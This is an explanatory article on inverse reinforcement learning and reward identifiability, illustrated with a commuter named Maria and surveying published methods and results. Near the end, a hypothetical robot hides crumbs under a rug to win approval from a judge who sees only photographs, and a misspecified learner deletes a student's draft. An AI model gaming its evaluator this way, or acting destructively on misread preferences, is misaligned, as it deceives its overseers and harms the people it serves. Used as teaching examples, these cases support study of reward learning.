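When Maria leaves the office, Q is θ for the main road and 0 for the canal. Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses equally likely: she doesn't mind traffic (θ = 0), or she dislikes it (θ = −1.39). The probability that she takes the canal is 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second. After one evening by the canal, the probability that she dislikes traffic is 0.8/(0.5 + 0.8), or 62 per cent. After ten evenings, eight by the canal and two on the main road, it is 87 per cent. Her choices at the bridge don't affect this probability, because both hypotheses give the towpath and the park equal rewards.

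Over all 100 evenings, the best-fitting value is θ = ln(20/80), or −1.39. In larger problems a computer cannot check every candidate, so it draws a sample from the distribution. The Bayesian approach also makes the earlier approach's assumptions explicit. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's margin method amounts to picking the most probable reward function under a prior that expects most rewards to be close to zero.

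### Maximum entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) starts by treating the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as kilometres of main road and number of left turns. Two sets of routes with the same average features then have the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A learner could therefore do as well as Maria, by her own standards, by using the main road on 20 per cent of evenings. But this doesn't determine how it should divide the other 80 per cent, and it could, for instance, take the towpath on all of them.

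Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which is a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. Among all the distributions that match the average features, this one adds no preferences that the features do not imply. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

P(route) = e^(reward of route) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For Maria, the probability of the main road is e^θ / (e^θ + 2). Setting this to 0.2 gives e^θ = 0.5, so θ is −0.69.

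With many features, a computer finds the weights step by step. The gradient, which shows how to change each weight to make the observed routes more probable, is

observed average of the feature − average that the current weights predict

If the learner starts with θ = 0, it predicts that Maria will take the main road a third of the time. The gradient is 0.2 − 0.33 = −0.13, so the learner lowers θ. It stops at −0.69, where the prediction is 0.2 and the gradient is zero.

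Listing every route through a city would be impossible, so the computer works backwards from the destination, using the equations

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of V(next state)

V(s) = ln(sum of e^Q(s, a) over all actions)

P(a in state s) = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first two equations together form the soft Bellman equation, and the third is the softmax policy. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the largest Q-value at s. In the soft version, V(s) is at least that large and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*).

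At the bridge, Maria has two actions with Q = 0, so V is ln 2, or 0.69. Without discounting, Q at the office is therefore 0.69 for the canal and −0.69 for the main road. The softmax policy gives the main road a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 2) = 0.2, as it should.

This estimate of Maria's dislike of traffic is half the Bayesian one, from the same data. The Bayesian choice model compares actions at each junction, while maximum entropy compares whole routes. If Maria didn't mind traffic, the Bayesian model would give the main road a probability of 50 per cent and the towpath and the park 25 per cent each, while maximum entropy would give each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues object that the Bayesian model gives equally good routes different probabilities only because of where the roads fork, and that its predictions can change for the return trip.

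But comparing whole routes has the same weakness as Luce's formula with red and blue buses. If the "towpath" and the "park" were only the left and right banks of the canal, few people would consider them separate options, and 50, 25 and 25 would be the better prediction. A map that showed a single canal route would change the maximum-entropy estimate from −0.69 to −1.39. So the inferred value of avoiding traffic depends partly on how the map divides the roads.

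Another problem arises when outcomes depend on chance. Taking the bus and trying the bicycle rack both gave Maria an average return of 4. But the 2008 method weights an action by the average of e^return, which is about 112 for the rack (3/4 × e⁵ + 1/4 × e) and 55 for the bus, so it predicts that she will try the rack two times out of three. In 2010 Ziebart and other colleagues introduced maximum causal entropy, which counts the randomness in the person's decisions but not in the world. It predicts that she will choose each option half the time.

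Ziebart and colleagues tested the original method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features covering road type, speed, lanes and turns, and predicted the routes of 7,403 trips that they had not used for fitting. On average the predicted route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 77 per cent for the Bayesian choice model, 75 per cent for a large-margin method and 72 per cent for predicting the fastest route. They also converted the weight the drivers placed on each kind of turn and road into seconds, so that these preferences could be compared.

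### The economists' version

Economists had already reached the same equations in a different way. In 1987 John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, extended McFadden's model of single choices to sequences of choices, an approach called dynamic discrete choice. In this model, the random disturbance in the value of each option is a private shock, ε(a), that Maria can observe and the researcher can't. For example, she might need bread tonight, and the baker is on the main road. She makes no mistakes and always takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Her choices look random only because the researcher can't see ε(a).

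Independent Gumbel disturbances gave the Bradley-Terry formula for a single choice between two options. If they are also drawn afresh at every step and have a mean of zero, they give the softmax policy here. The average value of the best available action, including its disturbance, is then ln(sum of e^Q(s, a)), which is V in the soft Bellman equation. The 0.69 at the bridge is therefore what Maria gains on average from being able to take whichever route suits her that evening.

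Kang proves that, with the same rewards and discount rate, the two theories predict the same distribution of behaviour, so recorded journeys can't show which is right. The difference still affects how to help her. A navigation program should send her along the canal every time if the 20 evenings on the main road are just noise, but let her choose if she had reasons for them. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies, but they mention an alternative in which entropy represents the effort of gathering information about the options.

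The two fields also use the rewards for different purposes. Economists mainly want to predict how people would respond to a change and whether it would make them better off. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences and used them to simulate the effects of other tax rates. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so there was little past variation to help predict the effects of a lower tax. The study found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most people better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions.

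Machine learning engineers usually want to build a system that behaves well, so they can often accept a wrong reward function if it makes a car drive correctly. Economists usually can't accept a wrong one, because several reward functions may fit the same behaviour but predict different responses to a new tax. Engineers face the same problem when a car trained in a city has to drive in the country.

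### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) is the largest published application of these methods to real behaviour. It models route choice on a road network with 200 million states, using 110 million recorded trips for training. The reward function has 360 million parameters, almost all of which are separate weights for individual road links. The rest belong to a neural network that uses features such as travel time, distance, surface and speed limit.

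Their algorithm combines the approaches described above. It assumes softmax choices for a set number of steps and the single best route after that. It becomes a large-margin method with no softmax steps, the Bayesian choice model with one, and maximum entropy with unlimited steps. Ten steps worked best, and training was 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may also consider the next few turns carefully and only approximate the rest.

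*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports that, for driving worldwide, the share of trips that exactly matched the suggested route rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. The baseline already combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For scooters and other two-wheelers, tested only in nine metropolitan areas, the share rose from 45 to 56 per cent, a relative gain of about 24 per cent. The paper also reports improvements in live experiments, but gives no figures for them.

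These results show that inverse reinforcement learning can work at the scale of the world's roads and can predict behaviour better than careful hand-tuning. They are weaker evidence that it learned what drivers value. In the nine areas, a reward function that was a weighted sum of features matched 45.5 per cent of driving trips, against 42.7 per cent for the hand-tuned baseline. Adding the neural network and the separate weights for each link raised this to 50.3 per cent, but some of those weights correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is almost never closed and drivers used the road regularly. The model learned a large positive reward for that stretch. Drivers presumably don't prefer that road for its own sake, and if someone closed the gate, a model using the learned reward would still route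 them through it.

The measure of success is also limited, because a program loses points for suggesting a better route than the poor one drivers take out of habit. The trips came from people who were using the app's navigation, so some of them were probably following its earlier advice. The model learns one reward function for each region, so it can't represent two neighbours who feel differently about motorways. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that it will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences.

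### Corrections and interventions

When Maria drags her navigation program's route from the main road to the towpath, her correction falls between a demonstration and a comparison. She produces the new route herself, as in a demonstration, but the safest conclusion is only that she prefers it to the route on the screen. She may like a route through the park even more, so a learner that treated the towpath as her ideal route would infer too much from a quick correction.

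The timing of a correction is also informative. If a passenger lets a taxi driver make four turns and objects to the fifth, the first four were probably acceptable. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) turns both kinds of evidence into comparisons. The data are 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

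To capture how people correct a robot, Wang and Fitzgerald match 30 points along the corrected path with 30 points along the robot's planned path, and assume that the person prefers the corrected one at each point. To capture when people correct it, they assume that the person judges each moment of the robot's behaviour before the intervention to be better than the next. They also tried a version in which the value rises to a peak and then drops. A small neural network learns values from these comparisons, using Thurstone's normal curve as the choice model.

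The researchers ran two indirect tests on corrections they had kept out of training. In the first, they inferred where the person wanted the robot to go. Comparing the paths point by point gave an average error of 0.07, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a target centred on the true goal, while comparing the paths as wholes gave 0.70. In the second, they predicted how soon the person would intervene. The assumption of steady decline gave the lowest average error, 0.94 seconds at the best setting, against 1.18 seconds for the point-by-point method.

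A combined system, with one value function for "how" and another for "when", did well on both tests, though not significantly better than the best single method on either. It did about as well for people whose corrections it had never seen, which suggests that it learned what most people expect of a robot arm. The experiment did not test whether it could learn how one person's wishes differ from another's.

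The test of goals is also easier than it might appear, because the researchers knew the correct goal for every training example and trained the value functions to point to it. A household robot would seldom have that information. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control the arm, so it is still unknown whether a robot that learned this way would need fewer corrections.

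## What unlimited data could and could not reveal

A hundred evenings of data gave only a rough estimate of the gap between cycling and the bus. A thousand would give a better one, but some facts about Maria's values would stay hidden however long anyone watched her. To identify which ones, we can assume that the choice model is exactly right, that the learner knows what each action leads to, and that it has unlimited data. Anything still undetermined under these assumptions can't be learned from more evidence of the same kind.

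### Rewards that no data can tell apart

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data that a person with those rewards would produce. Two reward functions belong to the same group if they produce the same data. With unlimited data, a learner can find the right group but cannot tell which of its members is the person's reward function. The reward function is identifiable if the group has one member, and only partially identifiable if it has several.

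Data that leaves more than one reward function possible can still be enough for some purposes. Suppose Maria always takes the best route home, which is the canal path, so she never uses the main road. Rewards of −1 and −2 for the main road could both produce these rides, and both lead to the same advice while the canal path is open. But they imply different answers to how long a detour she would accept to avoid the traffic. A learner can use either reward to recommend a route today, but it needs to know which is correct to plan for the closure of the canal path.

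### Potential shaping

Many of these groups arise from a change to the rewards called potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The change adds each state's potential when a person arrives and subtracts it when the person leaves. States where a journey ends have a potential of 0, so over a whole journey the potentials cancel, except for that of the starting point. This remaining term is the same for every journey from that point, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

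Suppose a ferry starts running near Maria's office. She can take the bus straight home, or take the ferry to the harbour and walk home. The states are office, harbour and home, and each reward depends on the state and the action. We ignore discounting and give the harbour a potential of −5 and the other two states a potential of 0.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the office, take the bus | −3 | −3 |
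| At the office, take the ferry | −1 | −6 |
| At the harbour, walk home | −1 | +4 |

With either set of rewards, the ferry and the walk total −2, which is 1 better than the bus, so Maria takes the ferry on 73 evenings in 100 if she chooses by the softmax rule. The shaped rewards describe someone who hates ferries and loves walking home from harbours. Because the walk has always followed the ferry, Maria's choices can't show whether she is that person.

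Now the ferry company opens a pier on Maria's street, and the ferry from the office goes straight there. By her true rewards, the ferry is worth −1 and the bus −3, so she will take the ferry on 88 evenings in 100. By the shaped rewards, the ferry is worth −6, so the learner predicts 5 evenings in 100 and recommends the bus. Her tastes haven't changed. The learner is wrong because its reward for boarding the ferry still includes the −5 for arriving at the harbour. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains that once an action leads somewhere else, the old shaped rewards are no longer a shaped version of the true ones.

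For softmax behaviour, it is possible to list every reward function that fits. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that these are the functions

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

where π(a|s) is the observed probability of each action, λ is the amount of noise in the person's choices, and v can assign any number to each state. The ambiguity therefore consists of one free number per state. Maria has three unknown rewards, and her choices supply only one number, the odds of the ferry against the bus. Two numbers remain free, one for the office and one for the harbour.

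### What each kind of evidence fixes

Skalse and colleagues work out the groups for the main kinds of evidence, assuming that the environment stays the same.

| Unlimited evidence | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Which actions are best in each state the person visits | How much better they are |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | How much better one action is than another in each state the person can reach | Potential shaping, and how the reward for an action varies with its outcome |
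| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | The reward for every step that can occur | Rewards for steps that cannot occur |
| Noiseless comparisons | The order of the options | The unit of the scale and often the relative sizes of the gaps |
| Choices between lotteries over whole journeys | The relative sizes of the gaps between journeys | The zero, the unit, and how the total divides among the steps |

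The first row assumes that when several actions tie for best, the person sometimes takes each of them. Without this assumption, a learner could not conclude that the routes Maria never takes are worse, because she might just have a favourite among equally good routes. The learner then could not rule out a reward of zero for everything.

The third row is the most favourable because judges can compare a single step with another step, or with nothing happening. If the learner knows the noise level, the logarithm of the odds that judges prefer the ferry ride to nothing gives the reward for the ride. Such comparisons would also settle the question about the harbour, because judges comparing the ferry ride with the walk would split evenly under the true rewards but almost always prefer the walk under the shaped rewards. This advantage disappears if judges compare only whole journeys from the office.

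It also disappears if judges compare regret instead of summed reward, as Knox and colleagues proposed. The ferry ride and the walk are both the best available actions, so each has zero regret under both sets of rewards, and potential shaping never changes regret. The choice model therefore determines both what comparisons could ever reveal about a person and how to interpret them.

### Why mistakes are informative

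Noisy comparisons can reveal more about a judge's values than noiseless ones. If a judge always prefers the ferry to the bus, the ferry has the higher value, but the gap could be 0.01 or 100. If the judge sometimes prefers the bus, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the proportion of choices for each into a gap, as it did for cycling and the bus.

The accuracy of the measurement depends on the assumed form of the noise. Suppose Maria prefers the ferry to the bus 73 times in 100, and the bus to walking 999 times in 1,000. The Bradley-Terry model gives gaps in value of 1 and 6.9. Thurstone's model, which assumes normally distributed noise, gives 0.61 and 3.09 in units of its own noise. Changing units can't reconcile the two models, because the second gap is about seven times the first under Bradley-Terry and about five times under Thurstone.

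The difference can change the advice. On a stormy evening the ferry has an 85 per cent chance of sailing. If it doesn't sail, Maria will have missed the last bus and will have to walk. Under Bradley-Terry, waiting for the ferry has an average gain of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 over the bus and an average loss of 0.15 × 6.9 = 1.04, so she should take the bus. Under the normal curve, the gain is 0.52 and the loss 0.46, so she should wait.

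In principle, unlimited data could show which of these two models is wrong, because they make different predictions about the ferry and the long walk. Bradley-Terry predicts that Maria will choose the walk about four times in 10,000, and the normal curve about once. Detecting that difference would take more questions than anyone will ask her, and both models may be wrong. If she pressed the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the options, every pair would split 90 to 10, and the learner could infer only the order of her preferences from the frequencies. The economists' models that Rawat and Rust survey similarly depend on assuming Gumbel shocks. Even with the right model, the learner needs an estimate of how erratic Maria's choices are to put the gaps between her values on the same scale as someone else's.

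Choices between lotteries, like Maria's answer about the bicycle rack, measure the gaps without relying on mistakes, but only if she judges gambles by their average utility.

### Moving to a new environment

When the goal is to find the best policy in the environment that produced the data, the ambiguity is usually harmless. Skalse and colleagues find that optimal behaviour, Boltzmann-rational behaviour and noisy comparisons each provide enough information to find it. Noiseless comparisons can fail, because the best policy may depend on weighing a likely gain against an unlikely loss. Two learned reward functions can also look very different yet lead to exactly the same behaviour, so a useful measure of the distance between them has to ignore shaping.

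A reward learned in one environment may not predict behaviour in a new one. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism that a model of people's old behaviour can't be relied on to predict their new behaviour, because people change their decision rules when government policy changes. Researchers infer rewards in the hope that these stay the same when behaviour changes, but the ferry example shows that learned rewards may not.

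Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. If Maria's journeys are again treated as single steps, trying the bicycle rack is worth 5 if she finds a bicycle and 1 if she doesn't. Her chance of finding one is 3/4, so the average is 4, the same as the bus. Rewards of 3 for finding a bicycle and 7 for not finding one also average 4, so they fit her choices equally well. If the city installs a second rack and the chance rises to 9/10, the true average becomes 4.6 and the false one 3.4. A learner with the false rewards would then tell her to take the bus, which is still worth 4, when trying the rack would be better for her.

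Other pairs of numbers would fit the old data and could give any average in the new environment. The theorem covers every action whose outcome probabilities have changed, even slightly, and applies to both optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour. This ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the state and the action, but shaping is still possible, and that was enough to cause the mistake about the ferry.

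Fu and colleagues therefore restrict the reward further, so that it depends only on the state. They prove that if such a reward explains optimal behaviour in one environment, it produces optimal behaviour under any other transition probabilities. The proof assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state, and that the possible transitions let the learner separate the value of the present state from that of the next. In small random problems with 16 states, their method recovered the true reward exactly. In simulated control tasks with changed dynamics, it still led to good behaviour when earlier methods failed.

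The condition on moves matters even in simple cases. Suppose Maria goes to the office every morning and home every evening, and the discount factor is 0.9 per half-day. Adding 9 to the reward for each stay at home and subtracting 10 from the reward for each stay at the office changes none of her choices, because the 10 subtracted half a day later is discounted to 9 and cancels the 9 added at home. A complete record of her choices therefore couldn't show whether she prefers being at home or at work. If she could take a day off, her decisions about when to do so would be informative.

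### Watching the same person somewhere else

The new pier caused the mistake, but it also provides the evidence to correct it. Before it opened, Maria's choices showed that

reward of ferry + reward of walk − reward of bus = 1

Afterwards they show that

reward of ferry − reward of bus = 2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a reward of −1 for the walk, which rules out the shaped value of +4. The rewards for the ferry and the bus could still both be higher or lower by the same amount, but this would not change any choice between them.

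Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to determine every reward up to a single constant added to all of them. The same rewards must apply in both environments, choices must follow the softmax rule, and the learner must know the noise level, the discount rates and the transition probabilities. The environments must also differ sufficiently. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether they do. With S states, the unknowns are the 2S values of the states in the two environments, and each combination of state and action supplies one linear equation. The rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2S − 1, which leaves one degree of freedom.

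Two people in the same environment can also provide this evidence if they have the same rewards but different discount rates. The more impatient person's choices depend more on the next step and less on what follows, so comparing the two people's choices helps separate immediate rewards from future ones. A deadline can also help, because the same person in the same place chooses differently as time runs out. Cao and colleagues show that choices made under a deadline can identify rewards that don't change over time, provided that the person's possible paths are varied enough and the value of the final state is known.

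In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that an experimenter who can design the environments needs only a few of them if people behave optimally. They also show that when the choice of environments is limited, repeatedly picking the one that would reveal the most next does nearly as well as the best possible selection.

An environment that differs only slightly helps little in practice. Suppose the ferry sails straight to Maria's street on one evening in 100, and she can't know in advance which. Her gap between the ferry and the bus would rise from 1 to 1.01, and the learner would have to infer the reward for the walk from that change of 0.01. An error of 0.1 in measuring the gap would become an error of 10 in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this in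 terms of the curvature of the loss. If changing the rewards in some direction makes the fit much worse, the data determine the rewards well in that direction. Along a shaping direction the fit doesn't change, so the loss is flat and more demonstrations don't help determine the rewards in that direction. They also extend earlier identifiability results, which covered finite sets of states and actions, to continuous ones.

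Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what people do, no number of environments is enough to identify the full reward function. Maria may be much happier on sunny days, but adding 5 to every reward on those days changes none of her decisions about how to get home. Missing her preference for sun is harmless in a navigation program, but not in one that advises her whether to move to a sunnier city.

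However, full identification is often unnecessary. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which rewards learned from two environments lead to the best policy in a third, even though the rewards are still ambiguous. After the pier opened, the data identified the reward for the walk and the difference in reward between the ferry and the bus, which is enough to advise Maria under any new ferry timetable. Assuming that rewards are weighted sums of a few known features also makes identification easier, but the learned rewards can be wrong if a feature that matters is left out.

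### Combining evidence and adding anchors

Someone could ask Maria whether she minds the ferry ride or the walk more, instead of waiting for a new pier. If she says she minds them equally, her answer rules out the shaped rewards of −6 and +4. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together always leave less ambiguity than either alone, provided each can distinguish some reward functions that the other can't. But within a single environment, most of the sources they study leave similar ambiguities, so adding a second kind of data may not help much.

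Comparisons of chatbot answers have a blind spot of their own when people disagree. An even split between two answers may mean that everyone finds them about equally good, or that both are controversial. A Gaussian reward model tries to represent the difference by giving each answer a mean score r and a standard deviation s. The probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends on

(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

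*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number, leaves these probabilities unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the level or scale of the scores.

Their remedy is to add two anchor questions about each answer on its own, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "excellent" is 2. If 84 per cent of judges call an answer acceptable and 16 per cent call it excellent, the thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean r is 1 and the standard deviation s is 1. If the figures for another answer are 69 and 31 per cent, the thresholds lie half a standard deviation from the mean, so r = 1 and s = 2. Judges comparing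 the two answers would split evenly, but the anchor questions show that the second is more controversial. Two anchors suffice because they give two equations for two unknowns. This works only if the thresholds mean the same thing for every answer and the scores follow a normal curve.

The method recovered both quantities in a simulation. On four datasets in which judges often disagree, it predicted preferences better than the alternatives and led to better chatbot answers. Existing datasets seldom contain such anchor judgements, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other reward models and language models acting as judges. The anchors improved training, but the experiments don't show that the resulting scale matches what people would call acceptable or excellent.

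### Several hidden objectives

Maria may also have trouble comparing two journeys when one is faster and the other is cheaper, because she cares about speed, cost and comfort. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows judges four responses: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. In its model, each option has a separate value on each objective. A clear preference becomes more likely as the total difference across the objectives grows, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences vary more from one objective to another.

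With unlimited data of this kind, a learner can recover the total value of every option, apart from the usual constant, but not always the separate objectives. Suppose the ferry beats the bus by 3 on speed and equals it on cost and comfort, so the differences are (3, 0, 0) and their total is 3. Differences of (2, 2, −1) have the same total and the same spread around their average, so they produce the same responses, even though the ferry is now less comfortable than the bus. Drago and colleagues prove that with three or more objectives there are infinitely many such alternatives, which correspond to rotations and reflections that preserve the total. With two objectives, the learner can't tell which objective is which or separate the size of a conflict from the judge's sensitivity to it, but there is no other ambiguity.

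The learner can still find the policy with the highest total. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones, as long as the learner doesn't set the judge's sensitivity to conflict too low. With three objectives, if a policy weights them nearly equally, no alternative is better on one true objective without being worse on another. For more uneven weightings, the paper proves only an approximate version of this result, and for more than three objectives it gives no such guarantee.

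These results assume that the number of objectives is known, that each is a weighted sum of known features, and that people are asked only for an overall verdict. If Maria also said which journey she finds more comfortable, the learner could distinguish (3, 0, 0) from (2, 2, −1), but someone would first have to know to ask about comfort.

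## Telling what people want from the mistakes they make

The last section assumed that the learner knows exactly how Maria's choices depend on her values, but in practice nobody knows this. Most methods assume that her choices reflect her values apart from random errors, which average out as the data grow. But if her errors are all in the same direction, more data will only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

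### Boltzmann rationality

The usual form of this assumption is Boltzmann rationality. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines it as the rule that a person in state s takes action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is again the expected return if the person acts perfectly afterwards. The Bayesian method described earlier uses this rule with β = 1. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. If two options differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one 52 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, 73 per cent at β = 1 and 95 per cent at β = 3.

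The best option is therefore always the most frequent choice and, as in the Bradley-Terry model, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

The Boltzmann formula is convenient, but it can also be derived from an assumption about effort. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) assumes that a person has a default way of choosing, q(a), and that departing from it takes effort. If the effort grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the default, the best compromise between utility and effort is to choose each action with probability proportional to q(a)e^(κU(a)), where U(a) is the action's utility and κ is larger for people who put in more effort. When the default treats all options equally, this is Boltzmann rationality. But if Maria's habit favours the main road by three to one and κ = 1, a learner that leaves out the habit will mistake it for a preference and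 overestimate the main road's utility, relative to the alternative, by ln 3, or about 1.1.

### Errors that lean one way

Suppose the city has installed its second bicycle rack, so that Maria finds a bicycle nine times in ten. If cycling is worth 5, the bus 4 and walking 1, trying the rack is worth 4.6 on average, and Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 predicts that she will try it on 65 evenings in 100. But Maria dislikes uncertainty and tries it on only 20. A learner that already knows the values of cycling and the bus can fit this only by estimating the value of walking at about −19. During the next bus strike, a program with that estimate would recommend even a very expensive taxi over a walk that she doesn't much mind.

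Errors about time can be just as misleading. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, some take the $100 instead of waiting a day for the $110. Ordinary discounting can't produce this reversal, because each day of delay multiplies the value by the same factor γ. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use hyperbolic discounting instead, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as 55, but viewed 30 days earlier, the same two rewards count as about 3.2 and 3.4. Someone who discounts like this makes plans and then abandons them. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about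 what the person values.

People also act on false beliefs. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student underestimated the work, but a model that treats mistakes as random error equally allows that the student overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming random error. A learner that attributes the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

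Sometimes the person never considered the better option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper, larger packet nearby. If the shopper saw only one packet, Boltzmann rationality gives the purchase a probability of 1 whatever the shopper's tastes, so the purchase provides no information about those tastes. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

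Freedman and colleagues found that the harm depends on which options the robot gets wrong. They prove that the errors help as often as they hurt, with an average loss of zero, if the shopper would choose the same packet from the robot's list of options as from the real one, and either list is as likely to be the robot's as the shopper's. In their simulations, the worst losses came when the best option was on the robot's list but not on the person's, and the person's list also had options missing from the robot's. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

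A person who judges a robot's work may see only part of it. Suppose Maria compares photographs of her kitchen from two evenings. On the first evening the robot swept up the crumbs, and on the second it pushed them under the rug and used the time it saved to water the plants. She prefers the second photograph because both floors look clean and the plants look better. Her choice is a sensible response to the photographs, but a learner that treats it as a judgement of everything the robot did will learn that hiding crumbs is at least as good as sweeping them up. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't correct this error. A learner that accounted for what the photographs left out could avoid it, but would still need other evidence to find out how she feels about crumbs under the rug.

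Even a person who can see everything may find it too hard to judge. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the probability that someone accepts a proposed change is

σ(κ(gain in value − ρ × difficulty))

where the difficulty grows with the size of the change and ρ is the person's sensitivity to it. If a new plan for all of Maria's journeys next week would be worth 1 more to her than the present one, but the difficulty term is 2, she accepts with a probability of only 27 per cent at κ = 1. A learner that ignores difficulty would conclude that the plan is worse than what she has.

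To correct for this, the learner has to estimate ρ. The proposals most informative about ρ are ones the person will probably reject. In one of the paper's examples, the gain equals the size of the change and the difficulty equals its square, with κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The person accepts a change of size 2 half the time, but the most informative response is to a change of size about 3, which the person accepts about 18 per cent of the time.

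### A planner and a reward function

If a learner knew which of these errors Maria makes, it could correct for them. One might hope that with enough behaviour it could work out the errors and the values together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person consists of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots.
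2. Behaviour can reveal at most the person's policy, π. To give the learner every advantage, suppose that it already knows π and the environment perfectly.
3. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π. Since the learner can already predict every action, further observation can't favour one fitting pair over another.
4. For every reward function there is a planner that fits, namely the one that produces π whatever the rewards are.

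Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. Three pairs fit any person's behaviour, including Maria's.

| Reward function | Planner | What this implies about Maria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Produces her actual behaviour, whatever the rewards | She wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She never makes a mistake |
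| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Every choice she makes is the worst available |

A program that used one of these pairs to help Maria would do anything, copy her exactly, or do anything except what she does, depending on which pair it used. In the last section, watching her in a new environment resolved the ambiguity about the harbour, but only because the learner had a correct model of how she plans. Without that model, each of the three pairs still fits her behaviour across all environments.

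Acting cautiously does not protect the program from high regret either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the program follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible for any policy and reward function. For example, in a single choice between two options with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, from choosing an option worth −1 over one worth 1. Tossing a coin limits the average regret to 1, and no other rule has a better guarantee.

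### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. A natural approach would be to choose the simplest pair of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

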